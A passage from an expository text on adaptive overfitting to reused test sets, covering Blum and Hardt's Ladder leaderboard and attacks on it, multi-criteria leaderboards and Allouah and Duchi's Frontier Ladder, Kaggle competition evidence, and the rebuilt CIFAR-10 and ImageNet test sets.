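The Ladder has one setting, a step size $\eta$. It computes each entry's average score on the holdout. If that score beats the displayed one by more than $\eta$, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and displays it. Otherwise the display stays the same. With a step of 0.05 and a displayed score of 0.70, an entry scoring 0.73 changes nothing, while one scoring 0.78 changes the display to 0.80.

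The proof takes four steps:

1. The displayed score is a multiple of $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and never falls, so it can rise only about $1/\eta$ times.
2. To record everything a team has learned, it is enough to list the submissions at which the display rose and the new values. For $k$ submissions, this takes at most $b=(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits.
3. There are at most $2^b$ such records, so the team could have arrived at no more than $2^b$ different entries. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then cover all of them at once, with a margin of order $\sqrt{b/n}$.
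4. A larger step reduces $b$ but makes the display coarser. The two errors balance when $\eta \approx \sqrt{\log(kn)/(\eta n)}$, which gives

$$\eta\;\approx\;\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Because $k$ is inside the logarithm again, extra submissions do little harm. With a step of 0.1, the record takes 168 bits after 400 submissions and 247 bits after 40,000. With a plain yes/no answer to each submission, it would take 400 and 40,000 bits.

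The numerical guarantee is still weak. For 4,000 photographs and a step of 0.1, the proof bounds the error at 22 points after 400 submissions and 25 after 40,000. The bound for 400 submissions is worse than the 18.7 points for plain yes/no feedback. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring rule can achieve an error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for entries fixed in advance.

A good step size is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt added a *parameter-free* version. It compares the new entry item by item with the previous best, and uses the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt n$ as the step. This is roughly a paired t-test at the 0.15 significance level. The step shrinks when two entries give nearly the same answers, which lets the program detect small improvements but creates a weakness.

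Blum and Hardt tested this version on real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, where 200 teams competed on 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items. They replayed the 1,785 submissions they could process and recomputed both leaderboards. Among the top ten, the entries in places 5, 6 and 7 changed order on the public leaderboard, and those in places 6 and 8 swapped on the private one. These changes mean little, because only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader after a correction for multiple comparisons.

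The replay shows that the Ladder would have done this contest little harm, but it cannot show much benefit because hardly any teams had overfitted. The top entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. The teams had also chosen their submissions in response to Kaggle's ordinary scores, and might have worked differently if the displayed score had rarely changed. Evidence that the Ladder protects against overfitting comes from simulations of the boosting attack. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to keep only the random lists that raised the displayed score, and the final score stayed within the range expected from the best of $k$ random lists.

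### Attacks on the Ladder

The counting proof assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) extends it to $M$ accounts and obtains an error of order $(M\log k/n)^{1/3}$, so the bound for eight accounts is twice the bound for one. A participant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

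*The Medical Segmentation Decathlon*, a report on a contest for algorithms that outline organs and tumours in medical scans, describes teams that opened extra accounts to get round a limit of one submission a day. The organisers disqualified the teams after noticing that some accounts had suspiciously similar results. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that organisers don't need to know who owns which account.

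Zheng also found a way to beat the parameter-free version. The participant submits a list with equal numbers of ones and zeros, then swaps a one with a zero in each later submission. A little algebra shows why this works. If $d_i$ is the gain on item $i$ compared with the previous best, the program displays a higher score when the total gain is positive and

$$\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^2>\sum_i d_i^2$$

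Correcting one label gives 1 on both sides, so the displayed score doesn't change. Correcting two gives 4 on one side and 2 on the other, so the score rises. The participant can therefore test pairs of labels and keep every swap that raises the score, whatever the size of the holdout.

Hiding the scores and showing only ranks isn't safe either. Zheng describes a participant with two accounts who submits the same guess from both, except for one label. The accounts' order on the leaderboard reveals which label is right. The participant then uses the lower-ranked account to test a change to another label, and repeats this until every label is correct.

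The most damaging attack on small holdouts needs only one account. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes it for contests in which teams predict a number from many measured features. The participant submits one simple model per feature and notes which submission last raised the displayed score. The feature in that submission fits the holdout well, perhaps by chance. The participant then submits models that pair it with each remaining feature, again notes the last rise, and keeps adding features in this way.

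The simulation used 120 samples, split about equally into training, public and final sets, with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. A model with no predictive power should have an average squared error of about 1. After ten rounds of selection, the error on the Ladder leaderboard was about 0.4, while the expected error on the final set was still close to 1. The attack takes up to 9,955 submissions, so it would be impractical under a limit of two a day. But the holdout of about 40 items is close in size to an agent contest's, and many honest teams also work by adding whatever last raised their score.

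Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy is LadderBoot, which adds noise to the released scores. The program draws a random sample of holdout items with replacement, averages the entry's score on it, repeats this $b$ times and releases the mean of these averages instead of the exact average. With 1,000 or even 100 repetitions, the noise was too small to hide the last rise, but with ten the rise was hard to find. A participant can remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores, so organisers still have to limit submissions or reject duplicates.

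*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduces the Shaky Ladder, a version of the Ladder that uses the sparse vector technique from Thresholdout both to decide whether an entry is an improvement and to add noise to the score it releases. Its error is provably of order $n^{-0.4}$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for the original. Hardt also proved that no rule that releases nearly exact scores can do better than about $n^{-1/3}$, so improving on that rate requires adding noise.

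That proof contains another attack. Random lists soon stop beating the best one so far, and the original Ladder then stops giving new feedback. But a participant who already knows the answers to some easy items can deliberately get those wrong at first and correct them gradually. This keeps each new random list close to the threshold, so the Ladder continues to give feedback. In Hardt's simulations of a majority-vote attack, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt n$ removed most of the false gain. For 4,000 photographs, that standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points.

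Even without an attacker, the Ladder's guarantee requires a very large holdout. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.01 requires a million items, which is $1/0.01^3$. Counting the bits in Zheng's proof for 400 submissions from one account raises this to about 14 million. Nobody knows whether so many are necessary. Zheng had found no attack that causes as much error as the bound allows, so the Ladder may work better than the proof guarantees.

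### A Ladder in a real contest

DREAM, a consortium that runs prediction contests in biology and medicine, has used a Ladder in one of its contests. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* (Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, in which teams predicted how strongly drug-like compounds bind to kinases, a family of proteins involved in many cancers. In one phase, teams could submit once a day for 60 days under a modified LadderBoot. For each submission, the program resampled the test items 10,000 times and compared the new entry with the team's previous one. It returned an updated score only if the evidence favoured the new entry by a factor of more than three.

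The organisers then chose the winners on 394 new measurements with different compounds, and allowed each team two submissions. The 20 teams that entered both main rounds improved their raw scores, partly because the second test was slightly easier. When Cichońska and colleagues compared the scores with a fixed baseline model, the improvement was not significant. We can learn little from this about how much overfitting the Ladder prevented, because the organisers didn't give any teams ordinary scores on the same test.

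Another DREAM contest, in 2022, limited feedback by simpler means. According to *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation*, teams could submit up to 20 predictions a week. The leaderboard showed only overall scores. It used 13% of the test data, and the organisers kept the other 87% for the final evaluation. Such limits lack the guarantees of Thresholdout and the Ladder, but they are easy to explain and leave most of the test data untouched.

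### Dozens of scenarios, chosen by hand

Agent contests lack the large holdouts and random sampling that these proofs assume. With 50 scenarios, swapping one can move an agent's average by 0.02, 80 times as much as swapping one photograph in a holdout of 4,000. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.025 would require Laplace noise with a scale of 0.8 for a single reply. Hardt's rule of thumb, $3/\sqrt n$, gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.42. With either amount of noise, a team could not tell a score of 0.70 from one of 0.78.

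Counting arguments need no noise and do somewhat better. Suppose a team makes 20 submissions and then builds its final agent. The table gives the 95% margin of error for that agent's holdout score, assuming that the organisers drew the test items at random:

| Feedback on 20 submissions | Possible histories | 4,000 photographs | 50 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | ±2.1 points | ±19 points |
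| Yes or no, at most three yeses | 1,351 | ±3.7 points | ±33 points |
| Yes or no every time | 1,048,576 | ±4.7 points | ±42 points |

Restricting the feedback helps in both columns, but 50 scenarios leave a wide margin of error even when the team learns nothing from the feedback. These are worst-case figures for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The real errors will be smaller if agents' long-run averages vary less from scenario to scenario, but no scoring rule can make up for having too few scenarios.

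The theorems also assume that the holdout is a random sample from a population. Organisers usually write each scenario for a purpose, such as testing how agents cope with free riders, so the holdout has no population to represent and the "true score" in the theorems has no clear meaning. Organisers could fix this by writing 200 scenarios and drawing 50 of them at random. Hoeffding's inequality also covers draws without replacement, so the guarantees would apply again, but only to the average over those 200 scenarios. They would not cover kinds of co-player that are missing from all 200.

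Some guarantees hold even when scenarios are not drawn at random. Differential privacy is a property of the scoring program, so it limits the influence of any one scenario however the organisers chose it. Dwork and colleagues' counting bound also works for any distribution over holdouts, including those whose items depend on each other. But the bound only multiplies the chance that a fixed entry gets a misleading score, and that chance is unknown for handpicked scenarios.

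With enough episodes, Thresholdout or the Ladder can also keep a team's score close to its agents' long-run average in the hidden scenarios, but not to their average in new scenarios.

Thresholdout also needs a training average that predicts the holdout average. In an agent contest, the hidden background agents are unfamiliar, so a team's training scores will often be too high. The theorem still holds, because it allows any training set or other way of estimating the score, but the budget runs out faster. If scores on the public scenarios run 0.10 above those on the hidden ones and the threshold is 0.04, nearly every submission triggers a disagreement, and a budget of 10 lasts about ten submissions. The budget would then be used up mostly by the difference between the two sets of scenarios. Adjusting the estimate for the usual gap would make the budget last longer, but the organisers would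 have to learn the size of the gap without using the holdout.

The Ladder needs no training set, so it is the easier of the two to adapt. Its parameter-free version depends heavily on what the organisers count as an item. Suppose the rule of waiting 200 steps raises a team's average from 0.70 to 0.78 over nine hidden scenarios with 100 episodes each. The agents gain 0.40 in each of three scenarios, lose 0.24 in each of two, and are unchanged in the other four. If the program treats the 900 episodes as items, the required improvement is about 0.016, so the leaderboard shows the new score. If it treats the nine scenarios as items, the required improvement is about 0.09, so the leaderboard still shows 0.70. Scenarios are the right choice because episodes with the same co-players are not independent.

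Counting scenarios also stops a team from probing them in the simplest way, by changing its agents' behaviour in one recognisable scenario at a time. Ignoring rounding and episode noise, the inequality above implies that no gain in a single scenario, however large, raises the displayed score, but gains in two scenarios at once always do. A team whose agents can recognise all nine scenarios would have to try pairs. There are 36 pairs, so a limit of twenty submissions would protect the holdout better than the Ladder's own rule.

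## Leaderboards that report several scores

The Ladder protects a holdout by changing the display only when an entry is a new best, but an entry can be the best on one score and not on another. A cooperation contest usually includes several games, and organisers may report a score for each as well as a total. AIcrowd's submission table for a 2022 contest in Neural MMO, a multi-agent survival game, has separate columns for staying alive, defeating opponents and gold, among others. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for industrial maintenance agents in which the organisers hid the test questions but gave teams detailed feedback by category.

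A team can use separate scores for each game to see which one needs work. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied how reporting several scores affects the reuse of a test. They proved that with enough scoring criteria, a leaderboard that reports only the best entries can need as large a holdout as one that scores every entry.

### Many ways to be best

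Records in a single ranking soon become rare. If 400 equally good entries arrive in random order, the chance that entry number $t$ is the best so far is $1/t$, so they set only about 6.6 records on average, and the other 393 or so reveal little. With several criteria, an entry that doesn't beat the best total can still be the best choice for someone who cares mostly about one game.

Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three entries and two criteria, which could be two games. They use losses from 0 to 1 instead of scores, so lower is better:

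| Losses in the two games | Average loss with equal weights | Loss in the second game alone | Best entry when the first game's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 | above 0.625 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | between 0.375 and 0.625 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | below 0.375 |

Suppose an entry with losses of (0.4, 0.4) on two games is followed by one with losses of (0.9, 0.1). On a leaderboard that weights the games equally, the first entry improves the record by 0.1 and the second changes nothing. If users can choose the weights, the second entry also sets a record, because it beats the previous best by 0.3 when only the second game counts. The leaderboard must then reveal something about that entry's performance on the holdout.

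Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest possible sequence of entries in which each new entry beats all earlier ones by at least a margin $\gamma$ under some permitted weighting. If a contest ranks entries by a single total and $\gamma = 0.1$, the capacity is 11, because a loss between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.1 only ten times after the first entry. If the contest ranks four games separately, the capacity is $4 \times 10 + 1 = 41$.

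If users may mix the four games in any proportions, the capacity is at least 41 and at most $11^4 = 14{,}641$. The upper limit comes from dividing each game's range into 11 intervals shorter than 0.1. Two entries that fall in the same interval in every game differ by less than 0.1 under any weighting, so neither can beat the other by the margin. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a small enough fixed margin, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

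### The theorem

The theorem concerns a leaderboard with $d$ criteria. After each of $k$ submissions, a user names a weighting, and the leaderboard estimates the best true score so far under it. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the smallest holdout that is always sufficient has size

$$n \;\sim\; \begin{cases}\log k & \text{for any fixed } d,\\[2pt] \sqrt{k} & \text{once } d \ge C\log k,\end{cases}$$

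where $C$ is a constant. Between these cases, the required size grows roughly exponentially with $d$ until it reaches the order of $\sqrt k$. By Steinke and Ullman's limit, that is the size needed to answer $k$ adaptive questions in full. Organisers can achieve it only by adding noise, because exact averages are open to the boosting attack.

The proof shows how an attacker can use a leaderboard that reports only winners to answer any question about the population. The attacker prepares a sequence of loss profiles, each of which beats all earlier ones under its own weighting. The attacker then shifts the losses in each profile by an amount that depends on the answer to a question but is too small to stop the entry from winning. When the attacker requests the matching weighting, the leaderboard has to report that entry's loss, and subtracting the known profile's loss reveals the answer.

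The $\sqrt k$ requirement still applies when the leaderboard shows only the winner's name. The attacker can submit two entries with the same profile, shifting one by the unknown answer and the other by a chosen threshold. The entry with the larger shift wins, so the attacker can narrow down the answer by repeating the comparison with new thresholds.

A leaderboard that ranks entries on one criterion at a time is much safer. For these rankings, the adaptive part of Allouah and Duchi's lower bound reaches the order of $\sqrt k$ only when $d$ is of order $k$. An organiser who shows only the best score so far in each of four games therefore keeps much of the Ladder's protection. Publishing every entry's scores in all four games removes that protection, because anyone can then compute any weighted total.

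One cannot tell from the theorem how many games are too many for a given contest, because its constants are unspecified and the two growth rates hardly differ when the number of submissions $k$ is small. For 20 submissions, the natural logarithm is 3.0 and the square root is 4.5; for 32,768, they are 10.4 and 181. In a simulation with 2,000 test items and 4,096 submissions, the smallest number of criteria Allouah and Duchi tried at which every random predictor could set a record was 36. With 36 criteria, the largest reporting error was typically over four times as large as with a single ranking. Contests with four or five games are far below 36, although a less carefully designed attack also works with five to ten criteria.

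### The Frontier Ladder

To limit what a leaderboard with many weightings reveals, Allouah and Duchi extend the Ladder to a mechanism that they call the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a list of profiles and handles each new entry as follows:

1. It computes the entry's average loss on each criterion over the holdout.
2. It finds the permitted weighting under which the entry most improves on the best profile in the list.
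3. It compares that improvement with a threshold, using the same noisy test as the Shaky Ladder.
4. If the entry passes, the program adds noise to its profile and puts it in the list. Otherwise the list stays the same.
5. It reports the lowest loss in the list under the weighting that the user requested.

The program has to check every weighting, not just the one requested at the time. Suppose the list contains an entry with losses (0, 1), and a new entry with losses (1, 0) arrives while the user is asking about the first game alone. The new entry doesn't improve the result for that game, but if the program discarded it, the leaderboard would be wrong by a full point when somebody later asked about the second game.

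Frontier capacity limits how often the list can grow, and therefore how much information leaks from the holdout. But the proof again requires an unrealistic amount of data. For 20 submissions, four games, 50 scenarios, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, its formula adds noise with a standard deviation above 1,500 to scores between 0 and 1. Reducing the noise to the level the proof needs would take more than 300 million scenarios. Allouah and Duchi leave open the problem of finding a simpler mechanism that works with realistic test sizes.

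### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi studied this danger using archived results from four collections of language-model tests. The four were HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, both from Stanford's HELM project; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's former ranking of open-weight models.

The attack resembles boosting with coin flips, but it mixes two real models, A and B, that tend to make different mistakes. Each submission is a *prompt router*, a random rule that sends each prompt to A or B. The archives contained both models' scores on every item, so Allouah and Duchi could score thousands of routers without running a model. After seeing the feedback, the attacker combines the useful routers into a final one that sends each prompt to the model most of them chose.

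The same routers, in the same order, received two kinds of feedback:

- *Scalar feedback* reveals a router's total only when it sets a new record. The attacker keeps the record-setters.
- *Pareto feedback* reveals a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker computes the totals and keeps the routers that beat the average of A and B.

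Pareto feedback, which reveals an entry if no earlier entry beats it on every criterion, reveals far more entries than feedback that reveals only record totals. If 400 equally good entries have independent luck on each criterion, Pareto feedback reveals about 22 of them with two criteria and about 99 with four, compared with about 6.6 for a single total.

In each of 250 trials, Allouah and Duchi randomly divided the test items into a reused part, which produced the feedback, and a fresh part. The *gap* is the largest difference during a trial between the best published total and the best total on the fresh part. The table gives its 90th percentile. A *false winner* is a final router that beats or ties every genuine model on the reused part but not on the fresh part. Each pair of results gives Pareto feedback first, then scalar:

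| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Submissions | Random routers revealed | Gap in points | False winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 12,964 / 0.01 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61% |
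| Average | | | | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95% / 49% |

The final router never ranked first on the fresh items in any trial. With Pareto feedback on HELM Lite, for example, the final router's average rank was 1.02 on the reused items and 4.06 on the fresh ones.

The gaps also include chance differences between the two parts of the test. Both kinds of feedback were used with the same routers and splits, so the average difference of 4.2 points is a better measure of what Pareto feedback added.

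The scalar results for LiveBench show the risk of using small holdouts. Only about two random routers per trial set a record, but each of them beat every genuine model on the 204 reused items. This is largely a selection effect, since one of 2,000 random mixtures is likely to do well on so few questions, and showing only records does not prevent it.

Requiring a clear improvement makes false winners less common. When Allouah and Duchi revealed only routers that won by more than half a point, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell from 93% to 67% with Pareto feedback and from 56% to 8% with scalar feedback. Much larger margins hid real improvements and made the published scores less accurate.

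### What per-game scores add to an ordinary total

Many contests show a team the total for every submission, which gives an attacker more information than the scalar feedback in this experiment. The attacker with Pareto feedback used the per-game scores only to compute totals, so the experiment does not measure how much those scores would help an attacker in a contest that already shows totals.

We can estimate how much separate scores help an attacker from the coin-flip example, in which a vote based on total scores reached 57.1%. Suppose the 4,000 photographs come in four albums of 1,000 and the leaderboard scores each album separately. The attacker can then hold a separate vote for each album, using only the lists that did well on it. Scores on 1,000 photographs vary twice as much as scores on 4,000, so the kept lists average 51.26% instead of 50.63%, and the vote reaches 63.9%. Reaching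 63.9% with total scores alone would take 1,600 lists instead of 400. More generally, reporting separate scores for $d$ games of equal size multiplies the false gain by about $\sqrt d$ while the gain is small.

Teams in a cooperation contest could use per-game scores in much the same way. Under AIcrowd's rules for the 2023 Melting Pot contest, teams submitted separate agents for each of four games, so a team could combine its best river agents with its best agents for the other three. The rules guaranteed only one average score for the hidden scenarios, but a team could still work out the change in its river score by changing only its river agents, resubmitting, and multiplying the change in the average by four. Separate scores would let it test changes to its agents for all four games at once, so 20 submissions would give about as much information as 80 with only the average.

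### Thousands of submissions against tens

Melting Pot allowed two submissions a day, so an attack with 32,768 submissions would take almost 45 years, and one with 2,048 would take nearly three. Melting Pot teams could get at most about 20 scores on hidden scenarios. The whole AssetOpsBench contest received 507 submissions from 349 participants.

But agent contests also have much smaller holdouts, and the bias from boosting depends on the ratio of submissions to test items. In the attack experiments, this ratio was about 10 for LiveBench and between 12 and 31 for the other three benchmarks. In the Melting Pot phase that Trivedi and colleagues describe, teams received scores on 12 hidden scenarios, so 20 submissions give a ratio of 1.7. That is well below the ratios in the attack experiments but above the 0.1 in the coin-flip example. The low limit on submissions therefore reduces distortion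 less than it seems to. A better reason to expect less distortion is that agents, unlike routers, can't easily treat each test item separately.

Allouah and Duchi state that their attacks establish a vulnerability but leave open how often it arises in ordinary model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models, then check whether the gains persist on new test items.

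Some evidence about development with a single score is reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents improve models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation set. Scores on separate test data rose along with validation scores throughout. Agents that were told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the exact score.

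Bertran and colleagues attribute this to how little information a successful strategy contains. For 38 of 41 improved models, a new agent given only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. Few strategies can be described so briefly, so the counting argument implies little overfitting. Agents tuned separately for each game would probably need longer descriptions, which weakens the argument. The validation sets also had at least 5,000 items, so the experiment is weak evidence about a contest with a few dozen scenarios.

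Blum and Hardt had another explanation for why heavily reused tests often stay reliable. They suggested that researchers in effect run the Ladder themselves when they respond mainly to convincing improvements over the previous best. Allouah and Duchi's results limit that explanation to tests with few definitions of "best". So even if leaderboards with one main score have been reliable, contests where teams follow many scores may not be.

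## Kaggle competitions and rebuilt ImageNet tests

Leaderboards with one main score have generally remained reliable despite repeated submissions. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used photo-labelling benchmarks, every model scored lower on the new photographs, but the models that did better on the old tests still did better on the new ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests with thousands of items, and the few small tests look much less reliable.

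### 120 Kaggle competitions

Roelofs and colleagues studied classification contests that drew at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. Of these, 34 scored entries by accuracy. Another 40 used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Seventeen used MAP@K, which rewards ranking correct answers near the top of a short list. The other 29 used one of two logarithmic losses, which penalize confident mistakes.

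Kaggle normally splits its test items at random and hides the final scores until the competition ends, so an entry's public score minus its final score estimates, with some random error, how much the entry overfitted.

For the accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues plotted final accuracy against public accuracy for every submission. In 33 of the 34 contests, the trend lay close to the line on which the two scores are equal. They then repeated the plots with only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. These are the four contests with the most submissions:

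| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Final items | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores match closely |
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public scores about 1 point too high |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Final scores about 1 point higher |
| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores match closely |

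The speech contest is the most relevant to agent contests because it had nearly eight submissions per public item, while a Melting Pot team had at most 1.7 per hidden scenario. Yet the best speech entries did slightly better on the final test than on the public one. This comparison makes Kaggle look a little more resistant to overfitting than it was, since the 24,263 submissions came from many teams and each team learned mostly from its own scores.

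Roelofs and colleagues also checked whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed, randomly split the items into a public and a final part, and calculated how often the two accuracies would differ by at least as much as they actually did. In the four contests above, improbably large gaps were mostly more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among the teams' first submissions, as expected from adaptive overfitting.

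Two things make this result less worrying. With 200,000 test items, even a difference far too small to matter counts as statistically significant. Many teams also use the same software libraries, so their models make similar mistakes and one lucky split moves all their scores together. A reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues concluded that the evidence for overfitting is strong but the overfitting itself is mild, which seems fair.

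For most of the accuracy contests, the average gap over all submissions was between −2 and +2 points, with about as many contests below zero as above. For the other metrics, Kaggle's data contain only total scores, so error bars can't be calculated, but the plots look similar. A few contests did not fit this pattern, and their descriptions or forums usually included a possible reason, such as a non-random split or a second stage with different test data.

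Roelofs and colleagues concluded that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary machine learning work, and that distribution shift may be the more pressing problem. They did not study regression contests, in which entrants predict a number. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a look back at the platform's first 15 years, by contrast warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. It ranks contests by the average difference between public and final scores, but this difference can also come from noise or a non-random split.

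### The five contests that did not fit

Five of the 34 accuracy contests had public scores well above their final scores. The gap was largest in a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, where the organisers confirmed that the public and final test items differed in kind. Two others had final tests of only 209 and 100 items, and a fourth had a public test of 90. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but all were recordings of brain activity from the same seven people.

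Roelofs and colleagues treat these contests as outliers. Small tests give noisy scores and make it easier for a team to work out which items are public. In these contests, the gap also shrank among the very best submissions, whereas adaptive overfitting should widen it. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that should withstand reuse.

Leaving these contests out makes sense for studying how reuse affects a large random test, but less sense for studying cooperation contests, which look more like the outliers. Four thousand recordings of seven people are much like 900 episodes with nine groups of co-players, because the number of people or groups limits what the score can show about new ones.

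Another reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues objected on similar grounds. The reviewer thought it was right that the brain-recording contest put different people in the public and final tests, because a random split would overstate how well a model works on somebody new. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is particularly troublesome when the data are nearly random draws. The Kaggle study provides little evidence about such cases, because it has few of them and cannot separate noise, distribution shift and overfitting within them.

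### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A Kaggle contest usually ends within months, but by 2019 researchers had been tuning models to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for it and found that a broad range of deep learning models lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy. A year later, Recht and colleagues tested more models and added ImageNet, finding drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

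The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 photographs from the same larger collection as the original, matched the mix of search keywords within each category, and had two graduate students label the pictures using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given object.

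The share of workers who tick a picture is its *selection frequency*. Pictures with a high selection frequency tend to be clear and easy. Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each category of the old test, then chose ten new pictures per category to match it, 10,000 in all.

The table gives some of their results. The last column converts the drop to another scale, which the text below explains:

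| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
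| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

New accuracy follows old accuracy almost in a straight line. In percentages, the best fits are

$$\text{new}=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7\quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2\quad\text{(ImageNet)}$$

The order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the best model fell to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, while most of the others moved by at most one place.

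Adaptive overfitting would have pushed the slopes below 1, because the heavily tuned later models would have lost the most. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues therefore think adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drops.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a harder test can produce one by itself. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose photographs vary in difficulty according to a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier with skill $q$ labels a photograph of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(q-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

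$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)=\frac{q-m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. A harder test has a larger $m$. If $\sigma$ stays the same, this lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ by the same amount for every classifier. Classifiers close to 100% lose fewer percentage points, which pushes the slope above 1.

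The table's last column applies this conversion to the published accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the best model and the much weaker random features lose the same 0.45, so a harder test is enough to explain both the drop and the slope of 1.69. On ImageNet, the best model loses 0.36 and the two weakest lose 0.31 and 0.32. For the best model, that difference equals slightly more than one point of accuracy, and its new score has a margin of error of 0.9 points. Tuning may therefore have inflated the top ImageNet scores by about a point, or not at all. The calculation assumes that the simple model is right, and Recht and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

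Their comparison also cannot detect overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, because a uniform drop would not change the models' order or the slope. To rule that out, they would need a new test drawn at random from the same pool as the old one. Kaggle draws its final tests this way, and its large contests show no uniform drop.

### How the rebuilding made the test harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people chose the photographs had caused the drop. They built two more versions of the new ImageNet test using clearer pictures. When the average selection frequency rose from 0.73 to 0.85, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. At 0.93, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

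The old test had an average selection frequency of 0.71 and the matched new one 0.73, so the new pictures should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to how the pictures were matched.

They compare it to matching a pile of trick coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If somebody flips every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keeps only the coins that landed heads every time, the two groups have identical records. Only more flips would show how different they are.

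Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The pool of Flickr candidates contained many more unclear pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. A candidate that 75% of workers ticked was therefore more likely to be a poorer picture with a lucky score than an ImageNet picture with the same 75% was. In a simple version of the model by Engstrom and colleagues, with $w$ workers per picture, the matched test is a mixture:

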